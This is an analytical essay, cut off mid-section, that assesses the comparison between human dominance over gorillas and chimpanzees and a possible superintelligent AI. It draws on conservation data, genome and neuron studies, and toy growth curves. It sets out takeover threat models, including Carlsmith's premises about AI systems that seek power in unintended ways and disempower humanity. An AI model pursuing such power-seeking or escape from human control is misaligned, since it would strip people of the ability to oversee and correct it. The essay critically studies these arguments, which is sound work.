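# Human dominance over other animals as an analogy for superintelligent AI

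## What the comparison with animals claims

Many arguments about the danger of advanced artificial intelligence begin with the position of humans among the other animals. Humans are much weaker than gorillas, yet human decisions determine how much forest gorillas have left. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. If somebody built one, then by the same reasoning humans would end up in roughly apes' position today.

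People have taken this comparison as a reason for caution, as a general law about minds and power, or as a prediction of what life under superintelligence would be like. Much of the disagreement about whether the argument is sound comes from failing to distinguish these uses.

### Four versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in the preface to his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on the actions of a machine superintelligence. The claim is about who decides a species' fate, so it applies as much to a gorilla in a well-guarded reserve as to one facing a poacher. He added that humans have one advantage, since they get to build the machine.

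Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have only as much of a future as humans allow them. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than themselves. Russell thinks the problem may have a solution. He favours building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to defer to them, and much of the book explains this approach.

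Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives more of the argument's intermediate steps. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's.) Ngo argues that humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. He also argues that AIs will eventually be better than people at the kinds of tasks that maintain this control. If those AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, which is why Ngo calls this the second species argument.

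Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the most guarded version of the comparison in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He argues that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans mainly because of a difference in intelligence, not physical strength. He concludes that chimpanzees would have had good reason to be careful about building humans if they had been given the choice, and that humans have good reason to be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves.

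Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. Human control over other species has limits, and it is debatable whether intelligence is the best explanation for it. A single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He considers it more important that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. He still thinks some of the worry remains, because intelligent agents have already transformed the planet once.

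### Intelligence and dominance

Russell, Bostrom and Carlsmith mean different things by intelligence. For Russell, a person or machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Bostrom, in an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word to mean something close to skill at instrumental reasoning, or finding means to an end. Carlsmith uses a looser and narrower idea, a cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He explicitly sets aside broader notions like "achieving objectives".

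If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's objectives, then it is close to true by definition that the more intelligent party tends to get its way. The hard question is then whether an AI that is very good at mathematics, programming and conversation is intelligent in that sense. On Carlsmith's narrower meaning, the link between intelligence and power is an empirical claim that could be false in a given setting, since a prisoner can be brilliant and still be unable to leave. Someone who shows that machines are becoming more intelligent in the narrow sense, and concludes from this that they will get their way, is using the word in two different senses.

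*Dominance* here means a relation in which one party's choices largely determine whether and how another lives, with little influence in the other direction. The dominant party need not manage the other's daily life. For example, nobody decides where a wild gorilla sleeps, but a government can open the gorilla's forest to logging, and gorillas have no comparable power over governments.

### The premises

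With those meanings fixed, the argument that the four versions share comes to this:

1. Humans dominate gorillas and chimpanzees.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. AI could come to exceed humans in intelligence by a margin comparable to the one between humans and apes.
4. The same cause would have the same effect, so such an AI would dominate humans.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans dominate the other apes. Whether intelligence explains that dominance is more open to dispute, since a rival account credits the culture that humans accumulate over generations. The comparison offers little evidence about whether AI could surpass human intelligence by as much as humans surpass the other apes, which is a question about technology. Short versions of the argument tend to pass most quickly over the step from greater intelligence to dominance. That step requires both that intelligence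 would bring an AI dominance as it did for humans, and that nothing in the new situation would prevent this.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only Bostrom's: human fate would depend on the AI. To conclude that humans would fare badly takes a further premise:

5. The AI would have goals that conflict with what humans want or need.

Ngo makes this a separate claim in his longer treatment. He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, misaligned goals, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. By "misaligned" he means that the AIs would pursue outcomes people would not want, and that their goals would trade off against human goals. This does not require hostility, since two parties who want the same land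 for different purposes are in conflict even if neither thinks much about the other.

Carlsmith adds a reason to expect conflict from a wide range of goals. Power is useful for nearly anything an agent might want to do, so an agent that plans well and understands its situation will by default have an incentive to gain power and keep it. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it doesn't try to spread or work against the people trying to stop it, as an AI with bad objectives and a grasp of strategy might. This argument is independent of the gorilla comparison, so someone could accept either one without the other.

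### When an analogy carries over

In an argument from analogy, we infer that an outcome seen in one case will have a counterpart in a similar case. The inference holds if the cause of the first outcome is also present in the second case and nothing there prevents the same effect. The number of resemblances between the cases is a poor guide to whether this is so. Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by blocking a certain enzyme. It will probably do the same in people if they have that enzyme and it does the same job in their bodies. It doesn't matter that both species have hair or that only rats have tails.

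The same test rules out some popular objections to the animal comparison and some popular arguments for it. An AI has no body, hunger or evolutionary past, but this is a *disanalogy*, a difference that bears on the conclusion, only if one of those things helped make humans dominant or shaped what they did with their dominance. Similarly, an AI's ability to write fluent prose is a relevant likeness only if fluency with language played such a role for humans. Applying the test means first identifying what put humans in charge of the apes, then looking for it, or for something with the same effect, in the relation between AI and humans.

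In Carlsmith's example, chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but do not dominate them, so a gap in intelligence is not enough by itself. Perhaps intelligence has to pass some absolute level before it brings much control over other species, or perhaps it has to be combined with something else, such as language, technology or large-scale cooperation. The argument can be revised to include either condition, but each changes what one should look for in an AI. If the condition is an absolute level of intelligence, humans have already passed it, and it is no longer obvious that humans would be to an AI what chimpanzees are to humans.

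### Illustration, law and forecast

How much of this a speaker has to establish depends on what they use the comparison for. Its most modest use is to illustrate how something could be dangerous merely by being clever, which people new to the subject often wonder about. Gorillas, for example, are strong but lost control of their future to a physically weaker animal. A single case shows that such a loss is possible, but not how likely it is.

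A more ambitious use of the comparison treats the apes as evidence for a general law that more intelligent parties come to dominate less intelligent ones. The evidence is thin, because humans dominate gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans alike, so the three count for little more than one instance. The mice are a counterexample to the law in its simplest form.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, rely on something like the law in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their first chapter treats intelligence as humanity's special power and defines it as skill at predicting and steering the world. The chapter opens with a parable in which gods compete by sponsoring species. Some two million years ago, the god of an obscure ape announces that the game is as good as won, though nothing about the animal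 seems to justify it. The point is that an onlooker would have badly underrated what that kind of mind could lead to. This does not establish the claim in their title, that everyone would die, so Yudkowsky and Soares support it with separate arguments, chiefly that present training methods do not let developers choose what an AI will end up wanting.

The most demanding use of the analogy is to forecast human life from the life of apes today. Elon Musk has offered several such forecasts. He made one in an interview for the podcast *The Builders with Walter Isaacson*, recorded on 6 August 2026 and aired on 20 October, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). Isaacson asked whether AI would take charge and people would take orders from machines. In a Chinese translation, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk answers that people need not become servile. He doubts, though, that humans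 could give orders to an AI thousands or even a million times more intelligent than they are, and he thinks the AI would probably not care about them. He adds that humans do not manage the lives of chimpanzees in the jungle but leave them to live in their habitat, and that a superintelligence might treat humans in much the same way.

This accepts the whole argument up to dominance and then predicts fairly comfortable neglect. In an older interview, Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, Musk drew a much bleaker conclusion from the same animals. He said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, "it pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". Both descriptions fit the facts about chimpanzees reasonably well, so those facts give no basis for choosing between the forecasts. The forecasts differ in how much the stronger party wants the habitat,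 which depends on its goals.

In *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (*The Economist*, 2026), Musk said that a curious, truth-seeking AI would foster humanity. He may be right, but the comparison with apes gives this hope little support, since human curiosity about gorillas has led people to keep them in zoos as well as study them in the field. On control, Musk said that with a large enough difference in intelligence, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". A few minutes earlier, he had said that no analogy or metaphor could illustrate the size of the change to come.

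By December, Musk had stretched the comparison further. On a podcast from the magazine *Tablet*, as reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he said humans might be a "chimpanzee tribe" beside digital intelligence. He also called them civilization's most reliable safety net, because they have proved reliable on Earth and superintelligence has not. That may be a fair point about engineering, but the comparison doesn't support it, since chimpanzees have never served as a backup for human civilization.

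### Brock's objection

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay dated 28 September, the writer Mike Brock (2026) objects that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities would make people helpless against a machine. In his view, a proper argument would have to identify what the machine can do and explain how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. The version he criticizes uses the word "smarter" to cover several separate claims, moving from being better at a task to being generally smarter, and then to being able to pursue a future of one's own choosing.

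Brock wants anyone who ranks humans and machines to say what the ranking measures. He cites François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because training and prior knowledge can make a system look good at a task without any wider ability. Brock also warns against confusing a goal in the engineer's sense with the experience of wanting something. For example, a system that resists interruption does not necessarily fear death.

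The warning about experience only slightly weakens the argument, because the premise about goals does not depend on experience. Carlsmith loosely defines an agent as a system that pursues objectives guided by a model of the world. Such a system could compete with people for resources whether or not it feels anything. Brock himself accepts that software with access to consequential systems can be destructive.

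His main complaint is harder to dismiss, and the more careful defenders of the comparison largely concede it. Ngo admits that the short form of the second species argument "relies on several vague concepts and intuitions", and he wrote about 15,000 words to replace them with a firmer argument. He also grants that the evolution of human intelligence and the development of AI are not fully analogous, and says only that humans are the best available example of a general intelligence. He treats the comparison as a starting intuition that other arguments have to support.

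Carlsmith goes further and leaves chimpanzees out of his formal argument. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power over people works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The second is that there are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems. The third is that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some of the flawed systems, once deployed, seek power and cause damage on a very large scale. The fifth is that the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth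 is that this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 he put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

That list names the capacities and sets out each step separately, as Brock asks. His objection therefore applies to a podcast guest who offers only the gorilla comparison, but much less to the people the guest borrowed it from. His point about opposition does apply to Carlsmith's fifth premise, that scattered incidents would grow into a general loss of human power. People would presumably notice a trillion dollars' worth of damage (Carlsmith's threshold for the previous step) and try to stop the systems responsible. Whether they would succeed depends on what each side can do to the other, and comparing people to a helpless animal assumes that they would fail.

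## Gorillas: how one species comes to depend on another

Bostrom and Russell both assume that the fate of gorillas depends on humans. Gorillas are a good species for checking this because biologists have counted some of them since the early 1970s and recorded what killed many of them.

### Numbers and causes

There are two species of gorilla, western and eastern, each with two subspecies. Nearly all living gorillas are western lowland gorillas, which live in the forests of Congo, Gabon, Cameroon and three neighbouring countries. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) combined eleven years of surveys at 59 sites, in which field teams counted the nests apes build. It estimated that about 362,000 weaned gorillas were alive in 2013 (95 per cent confidence interval about 303,000 to 460,000). That was well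 above earlier estimates, but the population was shrinking by about 2.7 per cent a year and had fallen by nearly a fifth since 2005.

The other western subspecies, the Cross River gorilla, has only 200 to 300 members left, according to WWF's *Cross River gorilla*. They live along the border between Nigeria and Cameroon, where people have cleared forest for timber, crops and livestock.

Grauer's gorilla lives only in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Fewer than 7,000 remain after a fall of roughly 60 per cent in about twenty years, according to *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). This is an account by Senckenberg, a German research institute, of an assessment for the IUCN, which keeps the Red List of threatened species. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* explains that the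 estimate rose from 3,800 to 6,800 after survey teams reached forests that had previously been inaccessible, so the numbers partly reflect where it is safe to count.

The mountain gorilla is the rarest and best-studied eastern gorilla subspecies. The usual population figure of 1,063 combines censuses from 2015–16 and 2018. Anne-Céline Granjon explains in *1,063 Mountain Gorillas* that this is a minimum, because it leaves out animals that the teams could not identify with certainty. In autumn 2026, a Ugandan official told reporters that preliminary results from a newer census indicate further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

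Hunting is the most widespread threat across 70 gorilla sites, followed by logging, farming and mining, according to *The APES Atlas*, a summary of reports from 2015 to 2025 by the German charity Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe. These threats make one another worse, since a road into a remote forest also lets hunters in. Strindberg and colleagues found that gorilla density fell closer to roads at unguarded sites but rose slightly at guarded ones, which suggests that the harm comes mostly from the people who use the roads. Gorillas were also more numerous where local people had a taboo against eating them, and scarcer where Ebola had struck in the previous twenty years.

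The presence of guards predicted gorilla numbers better than anything else the team measured. This may be partly because governments and charities have reason to post guards where gorillas are plentiful. Even so, nearly 59 per cent of western lowland gorillas lived in places without guards.

Mining affects Grauer's gorillas most. Much of their forest lies over deposits of coltan, an ore used in electronic devices, and hunters kill gorillas to feed the mining towns. Armed groups have made conservation work there very difficult.

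### The recovery of the mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas survive in two separate patches of forest. One covers about 450 square kilometres of the Virunga volcanoes, where Congo, Rwanda and Uganda meet, and the other is around Bwindi in Uganda. Up to 820 people per square kilometre live around the Virunga parks.

In the 1970s the Virunga gorilla population shrank as people destroyed habitat and set snares. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) puts the low point at 254 animals in 1981, though the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund puts it at 242. Dian Fossey, the primatologist who made these gorillas famous, did not expect them to survive to 2000, according to NRDC's *Against All Odds, Mountain Gorilla Numbers Are on the Rise*. The table gives later counts from the 2011 paper and from *Virunga 2015-2016 Surveys* (Hickey, Granjon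 and colleagues, 2019), with the average yearly change calculated from each pair of counts.

| Census | Virunga gorillas | Average yearly change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 275 | |
| 1981 | 254 | −0.8% |
| 1989 | 320 | +2.9% |
| 2003 | 380 | +1.2% |
| 2010 | 480 | +3.4% |
| 2016 | 604 | +3.9% |

If a population goes from *P*₀ to *P*₁ in *n* years, its average yearly growth is (*P*₁/*P*₀)^(1/*n*) − 1. For the last row, 604 divided by 480 is about 1.258. The sixth root of that is about 1.039, so the population grew by an average of 3.9 per cent a year.

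That figure is probably too high. The teams searched nearly twice as hard in 2015–16 as in 2010, so they were more likely to find gorillas. The 2010 count also includes a correction for missed animals, and starting from the uncorrected count of 458 would give 4.7 per cent. In *Estimating abundance and growth rates in a wild mountain gorilla population*, Granjon, Robbins and colleagues (2020) identified individuals using DNA from dung in the nests. The teams had crossed the forest twice, and the number of gorillas found both times let the researchers estimate how many had been missed. Applying the same detection rates to 2010, they estimated growth of about 3 per cent a year.

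After 1981, the gorilla population grew most slowly in the period that included the wars of the 1990s. Armed forces and refugees occupied land in and around the parks, but the number of gorillas still rose. Robbins and colleagues attribute this partly to local people not traditionally eating gorillas, and partly to tourism, which every side in the fighting recognized as valuable.

Tourism began in the 1980s as part of a wider effort that also included local education, law enforcement and a veterinary programme. Staff *habituated* some gorilla groups by visiting them peacefully until the animals behaved normally around people. In 2008 nearly 20,000 tourists visited such groups in Rwanda and brought its park service about $8 million. Tourism and charities pay for more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over twenty times the global average for protected areas. The staff remove more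 than 1,500 snares a year and guard each habituated group throughout the day. The work is dangerous, and according to WWF's *mountain gorilla*, 220 Virunga rangers have been killed on duty since 1925.

Because only some groups were habituated, Robbins and colleagues could compare two levels of care in the same forest. Every gorilla benefited from patrols and law enforcement, but only the habituated ones also had constant guards and veterinary treatment. From 1967 to 2008, after adjustment for animals that moved between groups, the habituated population grew by 4.1 per cent a year while the unhabituated population shrank by 0.7 per cent. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences could have contributed, but the researchers found that food supply, group size and chance explained little of the gap.

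They also estimated how much the vets had contributed. Vets had treated habituated gorillas 112 times for snare wounds, respiratory disease and other conditions. If all the treated animals had died, growth would have been 2.2 per cent. Treatment therefore accounts for at most about 40 per cent of the gap, and the researchers attribute most of the rest to better protection from poachers. Granjon and colleagues found that the pattern continued between 2010 and 2016. The number of closely monitored gorillas grew by 4.4 per cent a year, while the trend among the others was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

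Gorillas' own behaviour has some effect on their numbers, but not one comparable to that of poaching or guards. They avoid mining areas, and the Cross River gorillas have become extremely wary of people, but fights between groups can kill infants and adult males. *Mountain Gorilla Population Growth*, by Robin Morrison, treats social life as a limit on growth that may matter more as habitat shrinks. Gorillas also breed too slowly to make up for heavy losses. *Population dynamics of western gorillas at Mbeli Bai* (Robbins, Manguette and colleagues, 2022) found natural growth of only about 0.7 per cent a year in a Congolese national park, and could not rule out a slight decline.

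### Harm as a by-product

Some of this damage was accidental, but people also killed gorillas deliberately. During the 2015–16 survey, teams in the Virungas destroyed 384 snares, most of them meant for antelope and other mammals, and found a gorilla dead in one. Of the 26 habituated gorillas that people killed during the study by Robbins and colleagues, three died in snares set for other animals. Militias shot fifteen, and villagers and poachers killed the other eight for reasons that included capturing gorillas for the pet trade, protecting crops and getting meat.

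Still, hardly any of these people were trying to reduce the number of gorillas in the world. Hunters wanted food or money, miners wanted coltan and farmers wanted fields. The decline of the species was a by-product of these aims even where the death of a particular gorilla was intended. (Ebola is an exception, since it killed gorillas without serving anyone's purposes.)

This gives some support to the premise that an AI's goals could conflict with human needs without any hostility. The causes may differ, however. Much of the pressure on gorillas comes from poor or frightened people with few other ways to live. A superintelligence might have many ways to get what it wanted, including some that spared humans, but it would still need a reason to choose one of those.

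### Dependence without extinction

The gorilla case is strong evidence that one species can come to depend on another. Grauer's gorillas declined and mountain gorillas recovered mainly because of what people did, and the gorillas could not make people act differently. The case also supports the prediction that the dependent species loses range. The 2026 assessment, which measures how close a species is to full recovery across its historical range, scored mountain gorillas at 25 per cent and Grauer's gorillas at 15 per cent. The assessors concluded that even the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped, which supports the idea that the dependent species survives at the other's discretion.

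It is fair to say that gorillas depend on human discretion, even though humanity never made a collective decision about them. Some people set snares and others remove them, and a gorilla's prospects depend on who prevails in its part of the forest. Gorillas have benefited from these divisions among humans, but this does not establish whether humans could benefit in the same way from divisions among AIs.

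The gorilla case does not support a forecast of extermination. Governments have made it illegal to kill great apes wherever they live, and hundreds of thousands of gorillas are still alive. The case also does not show that extinction is certain, since one subspecies has more than doubled its numbers in the Virungas since 1981.

The gorilla case also gives some reason to doubt Musk's milder forecast that a superintelligence would leave humans alone. The gorillas that did best were those that people monitored every day and treated when they fell ill. Those protected only by patrols slowly declined, and most western gorillas don't have even that much protection.

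### Does human goodwill count for anything?

In *Domination*, an essay on AI risk, Matthew Butterick writes that Russell chose gorillas because readers recognize them as intelligent and feel kinship with them. Butterick thinks the same argument could extend much further back through evolution, to other species that lost out to their successors.

Butterick is surely right about the effect on readers, few of whom would imagine themselves in the place of a beetle threatened by a new road. But Russell had another reason to pick an ape. His comparison depends on a lineage that gave rise to its own superior, and few animals fit that description. The choice also makes the argument look weaker in one respect, because people like gorillas and give them protection that other animals don't get. In the Congolese forests where the Wildlife Conservation Society found stable gorilla and chimpanzee numbers,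 many other primates declined, probably because of hunting. One was the Ulindi River red colobus, an endangered monkey that few people outside the region have heard of. The comparison would be more alarming if it used the colobus instead of the gorilla, though it would move readers less.

The protection of gorillas can also support the hopeful argument that a superintelligence might come to value humans. Humans are the most powerful species on Earth, yet they came to value a weaker species that could not help them in a fight, and some people died defending it.

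The timing of the Virunga gorillas' recovery is evidence against attributing it to human intelligence. Humans were as intelligent in 1970, when the gorillas were dwindling, as in 1985, when they were recovering. Between those years, researchers publicized the gorillas' situation, conservationists organized, and tourists began paying to see them. Some of the goodwill was self-interest. The Ugandan official who described the latest census said that a share of tourism revenue helps local people see gorillas more as a livelihood and less as a threat.

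People's sincere concern for gorillas comes partly from having evolved as social animals that care for helpless young over many years. A gorilla holding an infant sets off some of the same feelings that drive this care. Campaigners and scientists then spent decades turning those feelings into laws and budgets. An AI would not have gone through that evolution, and being intelligent would not guarantee that it developed similar feelings another way.

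People leave most gorillas unguarded, even though protecting them would take little money. The $8 million that Rwanda's park service earned from gorillas in 2008 is a trivial sum by the standards of the world economy. A superintelligence with only a little goodwill might likewise fail to protect humans, even if doing so took almost none of its resources. A better reason for hope is that AI developers train their systems on human writing, which is full of concern for the weak, and can try to instil that concern on purpose. Gorillas never had any such influence over what humans came to care about. This hope depends on how well the training works, and human kindness to gorillas is no evidence about that.

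## Chimpanzees and humans: a small biological difference with large effects

Chimpanzees depend on human decisions much as gorillas do, but people who write about AI usually mention them to argue that a small difference in biology can have a large effect on power. Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives. Their genes are similar to human genes and their brains have the same basic layout, yet only humans have built cities and developed vaccines and nuclear weapons. If this is right, a modest improvement on the human mind might also have a large effect. This is a claim about *returns to intelligence*, or how much extra power a given increase in intelligence brings. Returns are steep if a small increase brings a lot.

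Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks whether an AI that improved its own design would gain enough from each improvement to make the next one, until it far exceeded humans. He treats human ancestry as part of the evidence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were much harder to get than the last. (He admits that this version is very oversimplified, but says a fuller analysis comes out roughly the same.)

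In an online exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees have at least "95% of the brain tech" but less than a tenth of humans' impact on their environment (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He asked where the chimpanzees were whose spaceships had got 10 per cent of the way to the Moon.

The 95 per cent is a figure of speech. Biologists have measured several things it might refer to, and the size of the difference depends heavily on what they count.

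### Two ways to compare genomes

DNA is a sequence of four chemical "letters", and the human and chimpanzee genomes are each about three billion letters long. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024) puts the difference between them at about 4 per cent. That includes more than 35 million single-letter changes, roughly 1.1 per cent of the genome, and over 90 million letters of rearranged, inserted or deleted DNA.

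Those figures come from genomes with many repetitive stretches missing. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues filled in nearly all of the missing parts for six ape species in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025). In comparisons among all the species, not just humans and chimpanzees, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape's genome either failed to align with another species' or did not match it one-to-one. These differences affected 5 to 15 times as much DNA as single-letter changes did.

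The 1 per cent and the 12.5 to 27.3 per cent measure different things. The first is the share of single letters that differ within the DNA that two genomes have in common. The second is the share of DNA that has no one-to-one match, because it appears in only one genome or in a different number of copies in each. A single copying accident can duplicate 100,000 letters of DNA, which adds as much to the second measure as 100,000 separate single-letter changes would add to the first. Some DNA also goes unmatched because alignment software has trouble with repetitive sequences.

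Neither percentage is a good guide to how different the animals are. Lancaster gives the difference between mice and rats as more than 20 per cent, about five times her figure for humans and chimpanzees, yet nobody thinks rats dominate mice. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) think it likely that only a small fraction of the tens of millions of mutations separating humans and chimpanzees matter much for human traits. They looked for regions of the genome that changed unusually fast after the two lines split, about six million years ago. They found 1,596 in the human line, making up about 0.05 per cent of the genome, and 2,517 in the chimpanzee line, so humans did not become powerful by having more fast-changing regions.

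### Counting neurons

Neuron counts are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (Franchini and Pollard, 2015) reports that humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. The gap is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. The human cortex is commonly said to have 16 billion neurons, about twice the chimpanzee number.

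That ratio is uncertain. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, traces the chimpanzee figure of 7.4 billion cortical neurons to a single female. For humans, he lists four studies with averages from 10.2 to 21 billion. In the study with the lowest average, one person had only 7.2 billion, slightly fewer than the chimpanzee. Differences in counting methods may explain some of this spread, but people clearly vary a lot, and the number of cortical neurons alone does not distinguish a person at the low end from a chimpanzee.

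Human and chimpanzee neurons are much alike. According to Lancaster, the human cortex has the same layers as the cortex of other great apes, with the same types of cell in similar proportions. Human neurons branch more than chimpanzee neurons, though, and some connections between brain areas also differ. Pittella describes a bundle of fibres, linking the areas for producing and understanding speech, that is well developed in humans and much reduced in chimpanzees.

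Yudkowsky thinks we can learn very little from the difference in brain size, because most of what separates humans from chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that it lies in how the brain processes information. He argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn an *Australopithecus* brain into a human one, it would probably have happened sooner. Anatomical research since then supports a larger role for size than he gave it, though a change in wiring could have large effects and still be hard to see under a microscope. If size accounts for most of the difference, AI developers might get similar gains by adding computing power to a design they already have, but if wiring does, somebody would have to find the right design first.

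Brain size alone cannot be the whole explanation, as elephants show. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to control movement. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but contained only 5.6 billion neurons.

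The researchers conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex explains why humans outthink elephants. They may be right, and the chimpanzee count falls between the two, as expected if they are. But Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that ability depends on the combined count in the cortex and cerebellum, which would put elephants far ahead of humans. Because researchers settled on the cortical count after the combined count had failed, it needs testing on more species.

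### Genes that delay neurons

In a fetus, cortical neurons come from *progenitor cells* that line fluid-filled cavities in the brain. When a progenitor divides, it can produce two more progenitors or start producing neurons. The longer progenitors copy themselves before they switch to producing neurons, the more neurons they can make. If every progenitor doubled one extra time, the cortex would have twice as many neurons, other things being equal.

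The *NOTCH2NL* genes seem to work in this way. They are partial copies of a much older gene, *NOTCH2*, which belongs to a signalling system that animal cells use to communicate. Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* that the human copies make progenitors renew themselves more often and become neurons later. Other apes have similar stretches of DNA, but apparently only humans make a stable protein from them, most likely because the human copies have lost four particular DNA letters. The researchers estimate that working copies emerged 2.2 to 3.7 million years ago. Lancaster describes an experiment on human brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, in which disabling two of the genes caused progenitors to turn into neurons too early.

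It would be a mistake to call *NOTCH2NL* the gene for human intelligence. Real and colleagues found one copy, *NOTCH2NLA*, in all 69 of the human genome sequences they analysed in detail, but another, *NOTCH2NLB*, in only 46. In *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) doubt that *NOTCH2NLB* could have enlarged the cortex by itself. When they tested it in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids, it increased the number of progenitors along the cavity wall but not the number that had detached from the wall, which a large cortex also needs.

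A neighbouring gene, *NBPF14*, changes the angle at which progenitors divide, so that more of the daughter cells detach from the wall. A day after the researchers injected it into mouse progenitors, 43 per cent of the resulting cells still touched the wall, compared with 66 per cent without it. With both genes active, the second population grew while the first kept renewing itself.

Some of the relevant changes are smaller than a gene. Franchini and Pollard review an experiment on a stretch of about 1,200 DNA letters that controls when and where a growth-related gene called *FZD8* is active. The human version has ten changes unique to humans, and the chimpanzee version has six of its own. Mouse embryos in which the human version controlled the gene developed a larger cortex than those with the chimpanzee version. Franchini and Pollard note that the two groups of mice may have received different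 numbers of copies of the sequence, which could account for some of the effect. They also recommend raising such mice to adulthood and testing how well they think.

None of these experiments measured intelligence. They are good evidence that a few small genetic changes can add many neurons, but no evidence that adding neurons brings a lot of power.

### Two curves through two points

To see how much we can learn about returns to intelligence from chimpanzees and humans, let *N* be the number of neurons in the cortex, which is 8 billion for chimpanzees and 16 billion for humans, and let *P* be power over the world. *P* has no unit, so suppose, arbitrarily, that humans have 1,000 times as much power as chimpanzees.

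A power law, *P* = *aN*^*k*, can connect the two points. Under this law, every doubling of *N* multiplies power by the same factor, 2^*k*. From chimpanzees to humans, *N* doubles once and power grows 1,000-fold, so 2^*k* = 1,000 and *k* is about 10.

A threshold could also account for the difference in power. Suppose power is proportional to the number of neurons, *N*, but somewhere between 8 and 16 billion neurons a species gains an ability that multiplies its power once by a fixed factor *m*. Humans have twice as many neurons as chimpanzees and are past the threshold, so 2*m* = 1,000 and *m* = 500.

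| Neurons in the cortex | Power under the power law | Power under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (chimpanzee) | 1 | 1 |
| 16 billion (human) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 32 billion (hypothetical) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

Both curves fit the data perfectly, but the power law predicts that a mind with twice as many neurons as a human would be 1,000 times as powerful, while the threshold curve predicts that it would be only twice as powerful. Assuming a different ratio between human and chimpanzee power would not resolve the disagreement. If humans were a million times as powerful as chimpanzees, the power law would predict another millionfold gain and the threshold curve would still predict a doubling.

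The power law also depends on which neurons one counts. With whole-brain figures (28 billion for chimpanzees and 86 billion for humans), *k* falls to about 6.2, and a further doubling of neurons multiplies power by about 71 instead of 1,000. The same curve implies that elephants are nearly 850 times as powerful as humans.

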